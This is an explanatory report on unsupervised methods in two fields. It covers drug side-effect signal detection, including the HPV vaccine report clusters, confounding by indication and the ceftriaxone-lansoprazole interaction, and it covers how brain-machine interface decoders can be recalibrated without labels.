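Embeddings represent each word or passage as a list of numbers, with similar lists for expressions used in similar contexts. A language model can learn embeddings from unlabelled text. They help when reporters use different terms for the same reaction. If two reports use "syncope", two use "fainted" and two use "passed out", no single term reaches the minimum of three reports, but together they do.

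None of these methods distinguishes the effects of a drug from conditions that merely occur alongside its use. For example, a topic model will tend to put a diabetes drug in the same topic as the complications of diabetes, and an embedding will place them close together.

### Psychiatric patients grouped by 1,190 events

The 2014 study *Patient stratification and identification of adverse event correlations* clustered patients instead of reports. A text-mining program searched notes from a Danish mental health centre and found possible drug reactions in 2,347 patients, with 1,190 different reactions in all.

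The researchers represented each patient as a list of 1,190 numbers, one for each reaction. Each number was the reaction's share of all reaction mentions in the patient's notes, multiplied by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of patients and *n* the number who had the reaction. The multiplier was 3.2 for a reaction that 100 patients had and 7.8 for a reaction that only one patient had. The researchers grouped the patients by hierarchical clustering, using the cosine similarity of their lists.

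The researchers inspected the results and chose by hand where to stop merging, which gave 720 clusters. Only 45 clusters had ten or more patients. The other 675 held 1,371 people, or about two each. We would expect this because 48% of the reactions occurred in only one patient, and the weighting makes such reactions count most, which makes patients look less alike.

One reaction dominated each of the 45 larger clusters, with a weight on average 8.2 times that of the next reaction. The largest cluster was essentially the patients with sedation. Clozapine was the main drug in the clusters marked by excess saliva, increased appetite, constipation and seizures, all well-known effects of the drug. The clusters therefore mostly corresponded to individual common reactions.

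The researchers also tested whether each of the 707,455 possible pairs of reactions occurred together more often than expected by chance. One method gave 262 significant pairs and a second gave 327, and 189 pairs appeared in both lists. Many were obvious, such as itch with rash, and some were odd, such as cramp with genital warts. Nobody checked the odd pairs in other patients, and the researchers say their dataset is too small to establish true correlations.

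The clustering used no labels, but the step before it searched the notes for words from a dictionary that the researchers had built from the official side-effect sections of 7,446 drugs. The program could therefore link a known kind of reaction to a new drug, but it could not detect a kind that no drug's leaflet mentioned. It also discarded symptoms that the drug was prescribed to treat, which again requires medical knowledge. In 200 notes checked by hand, it found 75% of the possible reactions, and 95% of those it found were correct.

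### The HPV vaccine clusters

In 2013, doctors and regulators in several countries raised concerns about lasting illness after HPV vaccination. Denmark reported postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up. Japan reported complex regional pain syndrome, which causes lasting pain in a limb, and the Netherlands reported long-lasting fatigue. All three are hard to diagnose, so Chandler and colleagues suspected that other reports described the same illnesses without naming them.

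They ran latent class analysis on 39,953 HPV vaccine reports 100 times, each from a different random start. They linked two reports if both landed in the same class in at least 90 runs, and chains of linked reports formed the final clusters. This guards against results that depend on one particular start, but as with the heart groups, a stable group may not be a disease. Of the 4,116 clusters, 54 had five or more reports.

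The four largest clusters held 71% of the reports and described known reactions such as sore arms, fever, rashes and fainting. Four much smaller clusters, with 694 reports in total, centred on headache, dizziness, and fatigue or fainting. Between 44% and 89% of the reports in these smaller clusters were classed as serious, compared with 24% of all HPV reports. Only about 15% of the reports in the smaller clusters named one of the suspected diagnoses.

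Two clinicians added labels after the clustering by reading through the 54 clusters and picking the ones relevant to the existing concerns. Reviewers then judged 77.5% of the 694 individual cases to be relevant, but they knew what they were looking for and did not assess a comparison group from other vaccines.

The PRR of 2.44 has a related weakness. Chandler and colleagues took the symptom combination from the HPV clusters and then tested it on largely the same HPV reports, so chance features of those reports counted twice. A fairer test would apply the combination to reports that arrived after the clustering. To limit the effect of publicity, the team used only reports from before 2015 and also calculated the PRR without Denmark and Japan, which was still 2.28. But the critical Danish coverage had begun in 2013, and reports from one country can follow news from another. Chandler and colleagues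 concluded that a causal link remained uncertain.

Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis on 963 serious Danish reports, this time including the years after the documentary. The reports fell into four clusters, which differed mainly in how much people had written. The median report listed 42 symptoms in one cluster and 20, 16 and 5 in the others. In the cluster with a median of 20, 95% of reports came after January 2015, and 45 of the 130 came during a spike that December. The researchers thought publicity had probably prompted these reports, though they noted that new diagnostic criteria for chronic fatigue syndrome, also from 2015, listed several of the same symptoms.

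Such symptoms are also common without any vaccine. In a Danish school survey that Ward and colleagues cite, 30% of 13-year-old girls had headaches every week and 20% felt dizzy every week.

Cohort studies compare the rate of illness in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so they can settle questions that reports cannot. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* (Henschke, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) combines such studies in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

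| Illness | Cohort studies | Person-years | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POTS | 2 | 1.1 million | 0.99 (0.46 to 2.22) |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome | 4 | 4.3 million | 0.96 (0.67 to 1.39) |
| Complex regional pain syndrome | 3 | 3.3 million | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.94) |

A ratio of 1 means equal risk. Henschke and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for all three illnesses and concluded that the vaccine probably does not increase the risk of any of them. The interval for POTS, a rare condition, is wide enough to include a doubling of risk. The ratio below 1 for regional pain probably reflects differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated girls, since there is no obvious way for the vaccine to prevent limb pain. A bias of that size could also mask a small harm.

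Chandler and colleagues had also objected in advance that studies that count diagnoses will miss girls who are ill but undiagnosed, the group their own clusters seemed to describe. *Human papillomavirus vaccination and all-cause morbidity in adolescent girls* uses absence from school as its measure of illness because vague symptoms are hard to study in medical registers. A diagnosis named in a report is not reliable either. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* (2026) found 136 reports of POTS in the US reporting system, of which only 66 met the diagnostic criteria.

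The scare reduced HPV vaccination in Denmark. More than 90% of Danish girls born between 1998 and 2000 had at least one dose, compared with 41% of those born in 2003 by September 2016, according to *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark*. Henschke and colleagues found that vaccination by the age of 16 cuts the risk of cervical cancer by about 80%. The scare began before the clusters were found, but the case shows why a safety signal should not be presented to the public as a finding.

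### When the illness looks like a side effect

The main source of false signals in health records and claims is confounding by indication, in which the illness that led to the prescription causes the event, as with the diabetes drug. Suppose 10,000 people start a medicine for stomach pain, and 200 of them have pain from an ulcer that a doctor diagnoses within the month. Among 10,000 people who start other medicines, doctors diagnose 10 ulcers. The ratio is 20, although the medicine caused none of the ulcers.

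More data does not correct for differences in health between people who take a drug and people who don't. If users of a harmless drug have 30% more heart attacks because they were less healthy to begin with, there would be 130 heart attacks in a study where 100 were expected, an excess of three standard errors. In a study where 10,000 were expected, there would be 13,000, an excess of 30 standard errors, so the false link between the drug and heart attacks would look far more certain.

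In *Medication-Wide Association Studies*, Ryan, Madigan and colleagues (2013) screened medicines for links with four health outcomes in two databases, one of insurance claims for 46 million patients and one of clinical records for 11 million. The analysis adjusted for several factors at once and had good predictive value, but no threshold removed all the false positives. A strict enough threshold would remove false signals caused by chance, but confounded signals can be as strong as real ones. Ryan and colleagues concluded that such databases can suggest associations but are unlikely to give definitive evidence of cause.

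Comparing a drug with others that doctors prescribe for the same purpose removes some of the confounding. So does comparing each person with themselves at a different time. *Population-based screening to detect benzodiazepine drug-drug-drug interaction signals* does this for people who take a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) with a second drug, and tests whether they have more injuries while they also take a third. This removes confounding by anything that stays constant in a person, such as sex or genes, but a new illness that leads to the third prescription can still confound the comparison.

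Reps and colleagues addressed the problem by adding labels. Their program collected known side effects and reasons for treatment from the internet and used them to label some of the events that followed each drug. Clustering then spread the labels to similar events, and a filter removed those that looked like reasons for treatment. The method's signals included tendon rupture after the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and kidney failure after the painkiller naproxen. Both side effects were already known, so they show that the method can recover rare side effects, but not whether it can find new ones.

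### Ceftriaxone and lansoprazole

In *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions* (2016), Tal Lorberbaum and colleagues at Columbia University looked for pairs of drugs that together lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover electrically. A long QT interval can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. They linked longer QT intervals to the combination of ceftriaxone, an antibiotic widely used in hospitals, and lansoprazole, a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid.

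The team searched 1.8 million side-effect reports for pairs that stood out. HealthDay (2016), a news service, described the evidence for this pair as both direct (reports of the heart problem itself) and indirect (other events that tend to accompany it). This step probably used some labels, because CredibleMeds, a website that lists drugs by their risk to heart rhythm, says its information contributed to the work.

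**Hospital ECGs.** The team then checked its candidates in 1.6 million electrocardiograms (ECGs) from 380,000 patients at one medical centre. On average, the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, was 12 milliseconds longer in men on both drugs than in men on either drug alone, and 9 milliseconds longer in women. Between 4% and 7% more of the patients on both drugs had an interval above 500 milliseconds, which doctors consider dangerous. Ceftriaxone did not have this effect with other proton pump inhibitors. Patients on those drugs have similar stomach complaints, so confounding is less likely to explain the result. ECG measurements also don't depend on anyone suspecting a side effect, which made them a good test of the signal from the reports.

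The heart resets after each beat partly by letting potassium out through a channel called hERG. The team measured the current through this channel in cells and found that the drugs blocked it. The experiment suggests a plausible mechanism but cannot show how many patients are harmed.

Seven years later, Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (*Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, 2023) studied 31,152 patients in 13 Ontario hospitals who received ceftriaxone and a proton pump inhibitor at the same time. Of the 3,747 who received lansoprazole, 3.4% had a dangerous heart rhythm or a cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of the 27,405 who received another proton pump inhibitor. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.3), or about one extra event for every 59 patients.

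The two groups were very different before treatment. Of the lansoprazole patients, 9.3% had been in intensive care, against 1.9% of the others, and 15.3% lived in long-term care, against 5.8%. They were also four times as likely to have been admitted after inhaling food or fluid into the lungs. One possible reason is that doctors choose lansoprazole for frail patients who can't swallow, because it comes as a tablet that dissolves and can go down a feeding tube. Bai and colleagues weighted the patients so that the groups matched on everything they had measured, but they had not measured difficulty in swallowing.

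The deaths suggest that the adjustment did not remove all the confounding. After the same adjustment, lansoprazole patients were 7.4 percentage points more likely to die in hospital. Even if every extra arrest had been fatal, arrests would account for only 1.7 of those points. Bai and colleagues accept that confounding may explain part of the gap, and whatever raised the other deaths could also have raised the number of arrests. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.7 with both lansoprazole and the heart events to fully explain the link between them, and thought this unlikely.

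A second weakness is the link to the QT interval. Only eight of the 126 events in the lansoprazole group were recorded as dangerous rhythms. The other 118 were cardiac arrests, which have many causes in very sick people. The database had no ECGs or event dates.

Later evidence adds little. *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* describes individual cases, with no comparison group. *Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events* (2025) found few cardiac events after ceftriaxone, but the patients who needed a proton pump inhibitor had received pantoprazole, so the study could not test the interaction. The effect on the ECG is well supported, but the size of the risk to patients is uncertain. Bai and colleagues suggest switching to another proton pump inhibitor in the meantime. This is sensible because switching has almost no downside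 for patients, whereas girls who went without the HPV vaccine missed its protection against cancer.

### Marking the results against known side effects

Following a single signal this far takes years, so developers usually test a method on a reference set, a list of drug-event pairs that experts have marked as true side effects or as unrelated. Known side effects are a biased sample. People discovered them because they were common, quick to appear or easy to tell apart from the illness under treatment, which also makes them easier for a program to find. Once a side effect is in the leaflet, doctors look out for it and report it more, which strengthens the signal the program is meant to find. A method can therefore do very well on the reference set but poorly on undiscovered side effects that are rare, slow to appear or easily mistaken for the illness.

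The unrelated pairs cause the opposite problem. Experts can mark a pair as unrelated only because no evidence has linked the two so far. If a program flags a pair with a real but undiscovered link, the test counts a correct answer as a false positive. For example, any list from 2015 would have counted ceftriaxone with lansoprazole as a mistake.

*A method for systematic discovery of adverse drug events from clinical notes* (2015) shows how hard the results are to interpret. The researchers used 9.5 million clinical notes to train a classifier on known side effects, so the method was supervised. The classifier had an AUC of 0.94 on drug-disorder pairs held out from training. They then applied it to 2,362,950 possible pairs. Even a 1% false positive rate would have produced more than 23,000 false alarms, so they kept only the 240 pairs that two other data sources also supported.

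Of these, 87 (36%) had support in at least one source whose information the classifier had not used. The remaining 153 could be false alarms or the new side effects that the method was built to find, and there is no way to tell which from the reference set. Even the 87 are not certain, because support in another database may come from the same confounding.

A fairer test is to give a program only the records up to, say, 2010 and check whether its signals anticipate the warnings that regulators later added to drug labels. The 2015 study included a dated list of label changes for this purpose. However, regulators often act on the same reports that the program analysed, and a publicised false alarm can also lead to a warning, so a match does not prove that the drug causes the side effect. The strongest check is a new measurement that is independent of both the reports and the regulators, such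 as the ECGs used for ceftriaxone and lansoprazole.

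## How can a brain-machine interface be recalibrated without knowing what its user intended?

Engineers have two main ways to recalibrate a decoder without asking the user to make set movements. Distribution alignment transforms new recordings until their statistics match those from the day the decoder was trained, so that the old decoder still works. Engineers can also guess what the user was trying to do, from where the cursor went or which sentence makes sense, and retrain the decoder on the guesses. Alignment can match the recordings incorrectly when the user's movements are symmetrical, and guessing fails when the decoder is too inaccurate for most of the guesses to be right.

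### From electrodes to cursor movement

The most precise interfaces use electrodes inside the brain's outer layer. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with T5, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. He had two 96-electrode arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. Each electrode, or channel, picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. A computer counts each channel's spikes every 20 milliseconds and smooths the counts, which gives 192 firing rates at each step.

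A linear decoder multiplies each rate by a weight and sums the results, once for horizontal velocity and once for vertical. With a constant for each velocity, the decoder has 386 parameters. Engineers normally find them in a calibration session with known targets. At each step, they take the line from the cursor to the target as the intended movement, and they choose the parameters that predict these movements with the smallest squared error.

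A linear decoder works because many neurons in the motor cortex fire faster for some directions of movement than for others. The standard description is

firing rate = *b* + *a* cos(*θ* − *p*)

where *b* is the average rate, *a* the strength of the preference, *θ* the intended direction and *p* the direction that the channel prefers. If *b* is 20 spikes per second, *a* is 10 and the channel prefers right, it fires at 30 when the user intends right, 20 for up or down and 10 for left.

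### Two kinds of drift

Suppose an interface has only two channels, both with these values. Channel 1 prefers right and channel 2 prefers up, so the decoder is

horizontal velocity = (rate 1 − 20) / 10

vertical velocity = (rate 2 − 20) / 10

The table shows the decoded velocity (horizontal, vertical) before and after two kinds of drift in channel 1.

| User intends | No drift | Channel 1 fires 5 spikes faster | Channel 1 now prefers left |
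|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Up | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Left | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Down | (0, −1) | (0.5, −1) | (0, −1) |

In the third column, a baseline shift pushes every movement to the right by the same amount. Channel 1 now averages 25 spikes per second, and subtracting 25 instead of 20 fully corrects the decoder. In the last column, the electrode has picked up a different neuron, which fires most for movement in the opposite direction, so the cursor goes the wrong way whenever the user intends right or left. Because the channel still averages 20, changing the subtracted value would not help, and the decoder needs a new weight.

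Even subtracting the average depends on what the user is doing. If the user moves right three times as often as left, channel 1 will average 25 without any drift, so subtracting that average would remove part of the real signal.

Wilson and colleagues found both kinds of drift in 73 of T5's sessions, recorded over five years. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. In one example, an old decoder had an R² of −0.21 on new data, and updating the averages raised it to 0.23. In another, the old decoder's R² was still about −0.02 after the same correction, while a newly trained decoder reached 0.53.

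Baselines can shift within minutes, while preferred directions usually change over days. After one to two weeks, the constant error from baseline shifts was typically 79% as large as the signal T5 produced when pushing hardest, enough to make control almost impossible. The researchers also measured the angle between the weights of decoders trained on different recordings, where 0° means the weights follow the same pattern and 90° means they have nothing in common. The median angle was 41° within a day, probably in part because each decoder was fitted to limited data, and 71° after one to two weeks.

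Engineers can correct baselines continuously while the device is in use. The more elaborate methods are for changes in preferred direction.

### Aligning two days with a rotation

Distribution alignment leaves the old decoder's weights alone and changes what goes into it. Many channels rise and fall together, so a few latent variables, called factors, can summarise them:

*X* ≈ *L F*

Here *X* contains the firing rates of all channels over time, *F* the factors over time, and *L* the loadings, which measure how strongly each channel follows each factor. Engineers train the decoder on the factors.

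On a later day, a program fits the factors again and gets new loadings *L*₂ and factors *F*₂. The new axes may point in any direction, because rotating the factors and the loadings together leaves the fit unchanged. The same freedom gave the heart autoencoders different latent variables in each training run. A step called Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation *O* that brings the new loadings closest to the old ones, *L*₁:

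minimise ‖*L*₁ − *L*₂*O*‖² subject to *O*ᵀ*O* = *I*

The condition allows rotations and mirror images but no stretching. The program then feeds *O*ᵀ*F*₂ to the old decoder.

For example, suppose that on the first day channel A had loadings of (1, 0) and channel B had (0, 1). Today the program finds (0, 1) for A and (−1, 0) for B. A quarter turn of the axes makes both channels' loadings match their first-day values exactly.

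This relies on A and B still recording the same neurons, so the program discards channels whose loadings have changed by more than a set amount, keeps a chosen number of the rest and fits the rotation to those. In *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020) tested this method in monkeys during live cursor control, without using any knowledge of what the animals intended.

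An earlier method, canonical correlation analysis, also rotates one day's neural activity onto another's, but it needs matched pairs of recordings of the same movement, with the same start, end and number of time points. Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* that movements in daily life rarely meet these requirements.

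Fewer channels stay the same as time passes, which makes the rotation harder to find. Wilson and colleagues therefore also tried aligning each day with the day before and combining the small rotations. Small rotations are easier to estimate, but their errors add up. If each estimate is off by about 5° in a random direction, the total will typically be off by about 20° after 16 days. The method can't correct this error because it doesn't compare its results with where the user was trying to go.

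### Adversarial networks and dynamics

A rotation can't undo changes that bend or stretch the pattern of activity. Generative adversarial networks, which researchers also use to find brain lesions, are more flexible. One network, the generator, transforms the new day's recordings until a second network can no longer reliably distinguish them from the first day's.

ADAN, an adversarial method from the same laboratory as the study by Ma and colleagues, also uses an autoencoder, but trains it on firing rates instead of scans. It adjusts the new day's recordings until the autoencoder's reconstruction errors are distributed as they were on the first day.

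CycleGAN drops the compression and works on all the channels directly. It adds a second generator that converts first-day activity into the new day's form. Training requires a recording converted in one direction and then back to match the original. This stops the first generator from, for example, turning all activity into a few typical first-day patterns. When Ma and colleagues compared the three approaches on seven datasets from six monkeys, CycleGAN performed best and was less sensitive to its settings than ADAN.

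Both adversarial methods treat each moment separately. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025) introduced NoMAD, which also uses the order of neural activity over time. On the first day, engineers train a model of how the latent variables change from one moment to the next, along with a decoder that predicts movements from them. On a later day, they keep both fixed and train only a small network at the input, so that the latent variables have the same distribution as before.

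### When the wrong rotation fits equally well

Alignment can get the directions wrong, for example when eight equally common targets are arranged in a circle. If two factors encode the direction, plotting one against the other gives eight clusters around a circle. Rotating the plot by 45° moves each cluster to where its neighbour was, so alignment can match clusters to the wrong targets.

Any method that compares only these distributions would score the turned version as highly as the correct one. With the turned version, the old decoder would send every movement to the neighbouring target. Eight rotations and eight mirror images fit equally well, but only one of these 16 solutions is correct. In the two-channel example, the neuron's switch from right to left also didn't change the overall distribution, so alignment would not correct for it.

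CycleGAN's extra rule doesn't help detect a 45° rotation, because turning the data by 45° and then back again restores it perfectly. Dynamics help a little. If activity circles clockwise, its mirror image would circle anticlockwise, and NoMAD could rule that out. But activity rotated by 45° still circles clockwise at the same speed.

Real recordings are never perfectly symmetrical, so the right rotation fits slightly better than the wrong ones, but noise can make a wrong one fit best. Channels that still record the same neurons can identify the right rotation, as A and B did. Wilson and colleagues think that the factor method fails after large drift because too few such channels remain. Activity that follows velocity forms a nearly circular cloud, which makes the rotation hard to determine. This explanation fits their results, although they did not test it separately.

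Moving in some directions more often than others also helps, but only partly. If the user moves right twice as often as in any other direction, only one of the eight rotations fits, but a mirror image that swaps up and down fits equally well. If the user favours right on the first day and up today, the best match will turn today's upward movements into rightward ones, even if the neurons haven't changed.

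Alignment therefore assumes that the user makes much the same mix of movements on both days. Unless stable channels determine the rotation, that mix must also be asymmetric enough to determine it. Alignment also assumes that the relation between the factors and the intended movement has stayed the same. Laboratory tasks easily keep the mix of movements similar because the experimenter chooses the targets, but a person who writes emails one day and browses photographs the next may make a different mix.

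Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces*, avoid the problem by aligning each kind of movement separately, so that a new day's rightward movements can only match earlier rightward ones. On the new day, their method needs to know the target of each trial, but not the recorded path of the movement. That works in monkeys following instructions, but the target labels are missing when someone uses the interface at home.

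### Working backwards from a click

An alternative to matching recordings relies on the fact that people move a cursor to reach something. In retrospective target inference (RTI), a program waits until the user selects something, either with a decoded click or by holding the cursor still. It then assumes the user was heading for that spot during the preceding seconds and labels the recordings from that time as attempts to move toward it.

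Suppose the user clicks at a point 600 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 300 from the top. Two seconds earlier, the cursor was at (200, 300) and moving diagonally upwards. The program ignores the diagonal movement and labels the firing rates from that earlier moment "400 pixels to the right". This is a pseudo-label, a guess that the program treats as correct when it retrains the decoder.

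The program leaves out moments when the cursor was very near the target, a click was about to happen, or the cursor was not getting closer to the target, because the user's intention is less clear then. If the windows before two successive clicks overlap, the program keeps the labels it assigned for the earlier click.

Retrospective target inference (RTI) can correct a decoder that is off by 45°. If the user always pushes straight at the target and the cursor always moves 45° to one side, the cursor spirals inwards and reaches the target after travelling about 1.4 times the direct distance. The user's click then identifies the intended target. At 90° the cursor would circle the target forever, so there would be no click to learn from.

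In practice, users also see the error and steer against it. Wilson and colleagues believe these corrections explain why, in their simulations, guessing the target could remove errors that had already built up, while aligning successive days could not. Old recordings lack these corrections because the user was steering with a different decoder at the time, so tests on them are harder for methods that guess the target.

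Gürel and Mehring (2012), in *Unsupervised Adaptation of Brain-Machine Interface Decoders*, reasoned that users work harder to correct a cursor that goes wrong, which makes their brain signals larger and more variable. Their program tried different decoder weights and favoured those that kept the signals small and steady. It needed neither targets nor clicks, but they tested it only on a simulated user. In a real person, signals could also grow for other reasons, such as excitement.

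### Guessing the target from the cursor's path

RTI learns nothing while the user reads a page or hovers over a menu, because there are no clicks. It also gives every label equal weight, however doubtful. Wilson and colleagues designed PRI-T (probabilistic retrospective inference of targets) to use the cursor's whole path and assign a confidence to each guess.

PRI-T is a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of hidden states from a sequence of observations. The hidden state is the target, which can be any of 400 squares in a 20 × 20 grid on the screen. The observations are the cursor's position and velocity every 20 milliseconds. The model rests on three assumptions:

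- At the start, all 400 squares are equally likely.
- At each step, the target stays the same with a probability of 0.999. Otherwise it jumps to any other square with equal probability.
- The cursor usually moves roughly towards the target. The probability of each direction is highest straight at the target and falls off on either side, in proportion to *e*^(*κ* cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle away from the target and *κ* sets how sharply the probability falls.

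The value of *κ* shrinks near the target, because even a small movement there can change the angle a great deal.

Weak evidence adds up over many steps. If two possible targets are equally far from the cursor, one straight ahead and one 30° to the side, and *κ* = 1, a single step favours the target straight ahead by a factor of *e*^(1 − cos 30°), or only 1.14. If the angles stayed the same for one second, the 50 steps together would favour it by a factor of about 800. The true evidence is weaker because engineers smooth the cursor's movement, so successive steps repeat much of the same information. The model treats the steps as independent, so it will tend to be overconfident.

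The program then works out the most probable sequence of targets and the probability of each target at each moment. It retrains the decoder by choosing the weights *D* that minimise

Σ *w* ‖*ŷ* − *D x*‖²

where *x* is the list of firing rates, *ŷ* is the line from the cursor to the guessed target, and *w* is the square of the highest target probability at that moment. A moment with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.25, so confident guesses count for more.

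These weights improved results on T5's recordings but made them worse for a second man, T11, whose data came from emailing, browsing and reading e-books on his own computer. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights may depend on the person or the task. The program can also take clicks into account, but this made almost no difference with T11's data.

The researchers used labels to choose the settings that control *κ*, trying many combinations on sessions in which they knew the targets. They also tested choosing the settings without labels, by picking those under which the model found the most probable path. The resulting decoders were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

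Methods that guess the target assume that the user pursues one target at a time, moves roughly towards it and eventually reaches it. They do not need the same mix of movements every day, so they suit someone who writes emails on Monday and browses photographs on Tuesday. They work less well for drawing or steering in a game, where the path itself matters and there may be no fixed target. PRI-T also needs a decoder that still moves the cursor roughly the right way. If the cursor always went 90° to one side, PRI-T would assign most of the recordings to the wrong targets and retrain the decoder on those incorrect labels.

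When Wilson and colleagues averaged the predictions of PRI-T and the factor method after a single recalibration, the average was more accurate than either method alone. This suggests that the two methods make partly different errors.

### Correcting text with a language model

An interface that produces text has no cursor path, but it can be recalibrated using the structure of language. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, used a language model to correct the decoded text, then retrained the decoder with the corrected text as pseudo-labels. For example, if the decoder produces "I wont to go hone", the language model can change it to "I want to go home", and the two corrected letters mark the decoder's errors.

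The corrected sentence doesn't show when the user attempted each letter or sound, so retraining has to score the whole sentence across the different ways it could line up with the recording. A cursor decoder, by contrast, gets a separate label for every 20 milliseconds.

Language is much less symmetrical than movement in a circle. A cursor decoder rotated by 45° still produces ordinary-looking movements, but a decoder that swapped every *e* with every *t* would produce nonsense that a language model would probably reject. The method assumes that users write sentences the language model rates as probable. If a user writes to a Mr Hone and the language model changes the name to "Home", the decoder will learn from a wrong label. Rare names, slang and mixed languages are most likely to be mislabelled, and repeated retraining could make the decoder worse at those words.

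### Decoders that need less alignment

Some engineers try to design decoders from the start to cope with changes in the recorded neurons. *SPINT* (Le, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats the channels as an unordered set, so the decoder doesn't depend on channel 17 recording the same neuron every day. A network summarises each channel's activity in a few unlabelled trials as a list of numbers, called the channel's identity. The decoder adds this list to the channel's current activity and combines all the channels to predict the movement. At each training step, the researchers removed a random share of the channels, from none to nearly all, so that the decoder would not rely on any particular group.

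SPINT trains on labelled recordings from several days, and its weights then stay fixed. On a new day it needs only the short unlabelled trials to work out the identities. On average, it predicted movements better than CycleGAN and NoMAD on all three datasets that Le and colleagues used, two from monkeys and one from a person controlling a robotic arm.

The unlabelled trials still have to contain enough information to tell the channels apart. SPINT infers each channel's identity separately by averaging over trials whose directions are unknown. If a user moves equally often in all directions, a channel that prefers right and one that prefers up can produce the same pattern of fast and slow firing, and so get the same identity. Nothing would then distinguish the channel that should push the cursor right. The three datasets used grasping and finger movements, which are less symmetrical than reaches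 around a circle, so the results do not show how SPINT would handle this case.

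## How long does unsupervised recalibration last, and can failure be noticed in time?

Unsupervised recalibration has kept an interface for writing accurate for more than a year and a cursor usable for a month, each in one person. In both cases the engineers updated the decoder repeatedly as the signals drifted. A single update after a long gap usually fails. Users can often see that a decoder has failed. In two people, a statistic calculated from the brain recordings also rose as control got worse. Nobody has yet shown that such a statistic gives reliable warning of failure in a decoder that keeps retraining itself.

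### One update after a long gap

In the most thorough test, Wilson and colleagues paired up the 73 sessions from T5's five years of recordings. For each pair, they trained a decoder on the earlier session, recalibrated it on half of the later one, and tested it on the other half. Three methods recalibrated the decoder without labels: the factor method, which rotates new recordings onto old ones; the adversarial method ADAN; and PRI-T, which estimates the user's target from the cursor's path.

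Each method was scored by the squared correlation between the decoded movement and the true direction to the target, as a share of what recalibration with known targets achieved. Updating only the average firing rates gave a median score of 0.78. The three unsupervised methods scored between 0.89 and 0.91, and averaging the predictions of PRI-T and the factor method gave 0.96.

These figures cover only the easier cases. Of the 2,628 possible pairs of the 73 sessions, the team kept the 239 in which updating the averages already worked to some degree. They also used known targets to choose each method's settings on pairs of this kind. The figures therefore measure how much the methods, once tuned with labels, can improve a decoder that still partly works.

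Across all session pairs, all three methods got worse as the gap between sessions grew, and they seemed to fail completely once the tuning had rotated by roughly 90°. This is the angle between the weights of the old decoder and those of a newly trained one, not the cursor's directional error. At 90°, the old decoder's output carries no information about where the user wants to go. T5's median rotation was already 71° after one to two weeks.

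It makes sense that the methods failed together, because each depends on something lasting from the first day, either a roughly usable cursor or a set of unchanged channels.

### Sixty simulated days

Wilson and colleagues reasoned that many small corrections might succeed where a single large one fails. Testing this on a volunteer every day for two months would have taken up too much of his time, so they built a simulated user. The program sees the cursor with a delay of 200 milliseconds and always pushes it towards the current target. Its 192 channels drift a little each day, at a rate matched to T5's recordings. After *d* days, the cosine of the angle between the original tuning and the current tuning is about

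0.91^*d*

which gives an angle of 24° after one day, 59° after a week, 75° after two weeks and 87° after a month. A method that updates daily therefore never has to bridge more than about 24°, as long as its earlier corrections were accurate.

The table shows the average time the simulated user needed to reach a target on day 60. Trials lasted at most ten seconds, so an average above eight seconds means the cursor was close to useless.

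| Method | Starting each time from the first day's decoder | Building on the previous day's update |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor speed adjusted, weights unchanged | 9.57 s | – |
| Factor method | 8.58 s | about twice the time with known targets |
| RTI (targets inferred from selections) | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |
| Recalibration with known targets | – | 1.54 s |

Chaining the updates restored the performance of both methods that guess the target, and neither then differed significantly from recalibration with known targets. Chaining also helped the factor method, but in some simulated runs the cursor was still uncontrollable on day 60.

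A further experiment traced the difference to accumulated errors. The researchers ran the chained factor method until its decoder was off by at least 70°, then continued for five more days with each method in turn. More data did not help the factor method correct its earlier errors, and at best it stopped adding new ones. RTI and PRI-T reduced the error to far below its starting point.

PRI-T also needed little data. After 30 simulated days with only 80 seconds of recording per day, its control was statistically indistinguishable from that of supervised recalibration, although supervised recalibration was slightly better at several other short durations. RTI failed when brain signals were weak, because the user completed too few selections for it to learn from. This happened at less than half of T5's typical signal strength, so it matters more for people with poorer recordings.

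The simulation favours target guessing because the simulated user pursues one target at a time and aims straight at it, exactly as PRI-T and RTI assume. The simulated drift was also unusually regular. Wilson and colleagues chose this because they expect future implants with more channels to drift more evenly, but the signals of people with today's implants can jump or even return to an earlier state. They also reset the cursor's speed every simulated day by trying ten values and timing the results, and a real user would need some equivalent.

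### Why old recordings can mislead

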